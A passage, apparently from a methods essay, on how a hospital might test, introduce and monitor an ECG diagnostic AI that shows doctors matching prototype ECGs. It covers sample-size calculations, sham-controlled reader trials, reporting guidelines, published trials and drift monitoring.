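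*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.60, *p*₂ is 0.50 and *p̄* is their average, 0.55. Using 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when none exists to 5%, and using 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The formula assumes a *z*-test for the difference between two proportions, the kind of test that Festor and colleagues used to compare hazardous decisions.

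The first square root is √0.495, or 0.7036, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 1.379. The second is √0.49, or 0.7, and multiplying it by 0.842 gives 0.589. The sum is 1.968, and its square is 3.873. Dividing by 0.10², or 0.01, gives 387.3, so each arm needs 388 readings. Detecting a 5-point fall, from 60% to 55%, would take about 1,530 readings per arm.

These figures hold only if every reading is independent, but one doctor's readings tend to be similar because some doctors are more skilled or more sceptical than others. The usual correction is to multiply the number of readings by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of readings per doctor and ρ is the correlation between two readings by the same doctor. If each doctor reads 20 wrong outputs and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each arm then needs 757 readings from 38 doctors, so three arms need 114 doctors. If ρ is 0.10, the total rises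 to 171 doctors.

Adding more doctors cannot make up for using too few ECGs, which was also a weakness of the student study. The researchers should spread the readings over a few hundred ECGs and use a statistical model that accounts for differences between doctors and between ECGs.

The doctors also need to read ECGs that the program got right. Each doctor would read 100 ECGs to encounter 20 errors if the program is right 80% of the time, or 400 if it is right 95% of the time. Including a higher share of errors would shorten the sessions but, as in the Czech experiment, could make doctors unusually suspicious.

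Another way to reduce the number of doctors needed is to have each one use every display on different ECGs. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) had 85 clinical participants each use four displays in random order: an AI model's advice alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, and with both. The researchers told participants that each display came from a different AI model, so that their opinion of one would not affect how they used the next. In a sham trial, the same precaution would help keep doctors who notice poor random matches from dismissing the true ones.

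The calculated number of readings is enough to detect a difference between two displays but too few to show that they are equally good. With 388 independent readings per arm and 55% correct in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −7 to +7 percentage points. If the hospital considers differences below 5 points unimportant, it needs about 1,700 readings per arm for an 80% chance of showing that the true difference is that small.

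*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of electricity forecasts and defined in advance a range of effects too small to matter, equivalent to about 5 points. In one comparison, the explanation had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. This did not show that the effect was negligible, because the analysis gave only a 35% probability that the true effect lay within that range.

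The readers were language models, so the results are weak evidence about doctors, but they are another reason to include a sham arm. The explanations raised the models' confidence without improving accuracy in any of five tasks. In a placebo test, the extra confidence came from the presence of text, whatever its content. For unusual inputs, the explanations also seemed to make the models worse at flagging unreliable forecasts.

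### From simulated readings to patients

A reader trial uses stored ECGs, so doctors' mistakes harm no one. The next step could be a realistic simulation. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes a protocol in which researchers identify hazards, turn them into specific requirements for the software and its interface, and then test the system outside live ambulance services. They plan to measure users' workload and how quickly they recognise an emergency and act. An emergency department would need the same measurements, because a display that improves accuracy could still delay treatment.

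Researchers could then introduce the program on a small scale in one department. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting such early studies, covers the users and their training, how often they agreed with the system, any errors, and any changes to the system during the study. Studies of a prototype display should also report how often doctors opened or examined the matching ECG. Under CONSORT-AI, the corresponding guideline for randomised trials, researchers should explain how the AI's output contributed to decisions and describe any analysis of its errors. These guidelines help readers judge a study, but they don't set the results a product must achieve.

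Existing trials show that randomised tests of ECG programs are feasible in ordinary care. EAGLE randomly assigned 120 primary care teams, with 22,641 patients, to receive the AI's results or not. Assigning whole teams reduced the risk that doctors with access to the AI would influence the care of patients in the comparison group. Within 90 days, doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients in the AI group and 1.6% in the comparison group. In a trial of nearly 16,000 patients in Taiwan, physicians received AI warnings based on ECGs (Lin et al., 2024). Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings died, as did 4.3% in the comparison group.

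Both trials compared care with and without AI. A trial of whether similar cases help would need to give every team the same AI diagnoses but show the matching ECGs to only some teams. This effect would be much harder to detect. Suppose the AI is right for 95% of patients and doctors accept all of its correct diagnoses. If seeing the matching ECGs raises the share of AI errors that doctors catch from 50% to 60%, the share of correct decisions rises only from 97.5% to 98.0%. Detecting this would take about 13,800 patients per arm, and more once the calculation accounts for assigning whole teams.

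Few companies would run a trial of that size for one display feature. A more realistic minimum is a reader trial that includes enough wrong classifier outputs, followed by a smaller live study to check for delays, unexpected uses and serious errors.

### Monitoring after release

All of these results could become outdated when the hospital buys new ECG machines, changes a filter setting or begins treating different patients. With a prototype model, the hospital can watch for such changes by counting how often each prototype is the best match. Suppose a prototype is normally the best match for 10% of infarction alarms. In a month with 100 alarms, the hospital would expect about 10 such matches, with a standard deviation of 3. If there were 20, someone should investigate.

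An alert might come from a group of similar patients, or from a new filter that makes many ECGs resemble that prototype. Some alerts would also occur by chance. Checking 18 infarction prototypes every month would mean 216 comparisons a year. A threshold of two standard deviations would produce several false alarms a year, while a threshold of three should produce fewer than one.

Counts of matches can reveal a change, but they can't show whether the diagnoses have become worse. To find that out, the hospital needs to follow up patients, including those for whom the program raised no alarm. Doctors usually investigate patients with an alarm more thoroughly, so infarctions the program missed may stay hidden. Checking blood tests and later admissions for a random sample of patients without an alarm would uncover some of these infarctions.

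After months with an accurate program, doctors may also start to accept its diagnoses more quickly and look at the matching ECG less often. The hospital could track how often doctors reject the program's diagnoses that later prove wrong. It should also test its monitoring, for instance by applying a new filter to the ECGs in a copy of the system and recording how long staff take to notice. Neither Sethi and colleagues nor Song and colleagues report monitoring a model in use.

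### What to do if a sub-claim fails

If the program is inaccurate on local patients, the hospital should not use it for diagnosis, however good its examples look. If it works with only some machines or filter settings, the hospital could restrict it to those until the developer fixes the problem. If any of the other sub-claims fails, the hospital has more choice about what to do.

A display could fail the tests of contribution and highlighting, which check whether it explains the diagnosis, and still help doctors in the reader trial. The hospital could then keep it as a set of reference examples, provided the screen did not present them as the reasons for the diagnosis.

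If the display doesn't help doctors catch errors, the simplest alternative is to show the diagnosis without it. But the hospital would then have little reason to prefer a prototype model to an ordinary network, which may be slightly more accurate.

The contrasting cases described earlier would be a better alternative if doctors accept wrong diagnoses because they see no evidence against them. *PCNN* (2023) describes an experiment in which people accepted or rejected a program's classification of a photograph after seeing five similar images, with the program's confidence scores hidden. They were more accurate when each image came from a different likely class than when all five came from the class the program ranked most likely. An ECG display could show the closest left bundle branch block and the closest normal ECG alongside the infarction match.

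Showing doctors example ECGs for three possible diagnoses instead of one would need a new reader trial, because three ECGs take longer to compare and the alternatives might make doctors doubt correct diagnoses. A suitable control would show randomly chosen ECGs with the same three diagnoses.

The hospital or developer could also use prototypes only to audit the model before release. Cardiologists would check the examples, and emergency doctors would never see them. This use has better evidence, since Sethi and colleagues' reviewers found label errors. It would not need a trial of diagnostic decisions, because no doctor would rely on a prototype when treating a patient.

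Using prototypes to find faults would still need to be compared with other methods. Developers could deliberately mislabel some training ECGs, retrain the model, and give one group of cardiologists the prototypes and another group the same number of ECGs that an automatic method had flagged as suspicious. If the developers mislabelled 50 ECGs at random, only about three would probably become prototypes, because ProtoECGNet uses at most 6% of its training ECGs as prototypes. The comparison should therefore measure both how many wrong labels each group finds and how much the model improves once the developers correct them.
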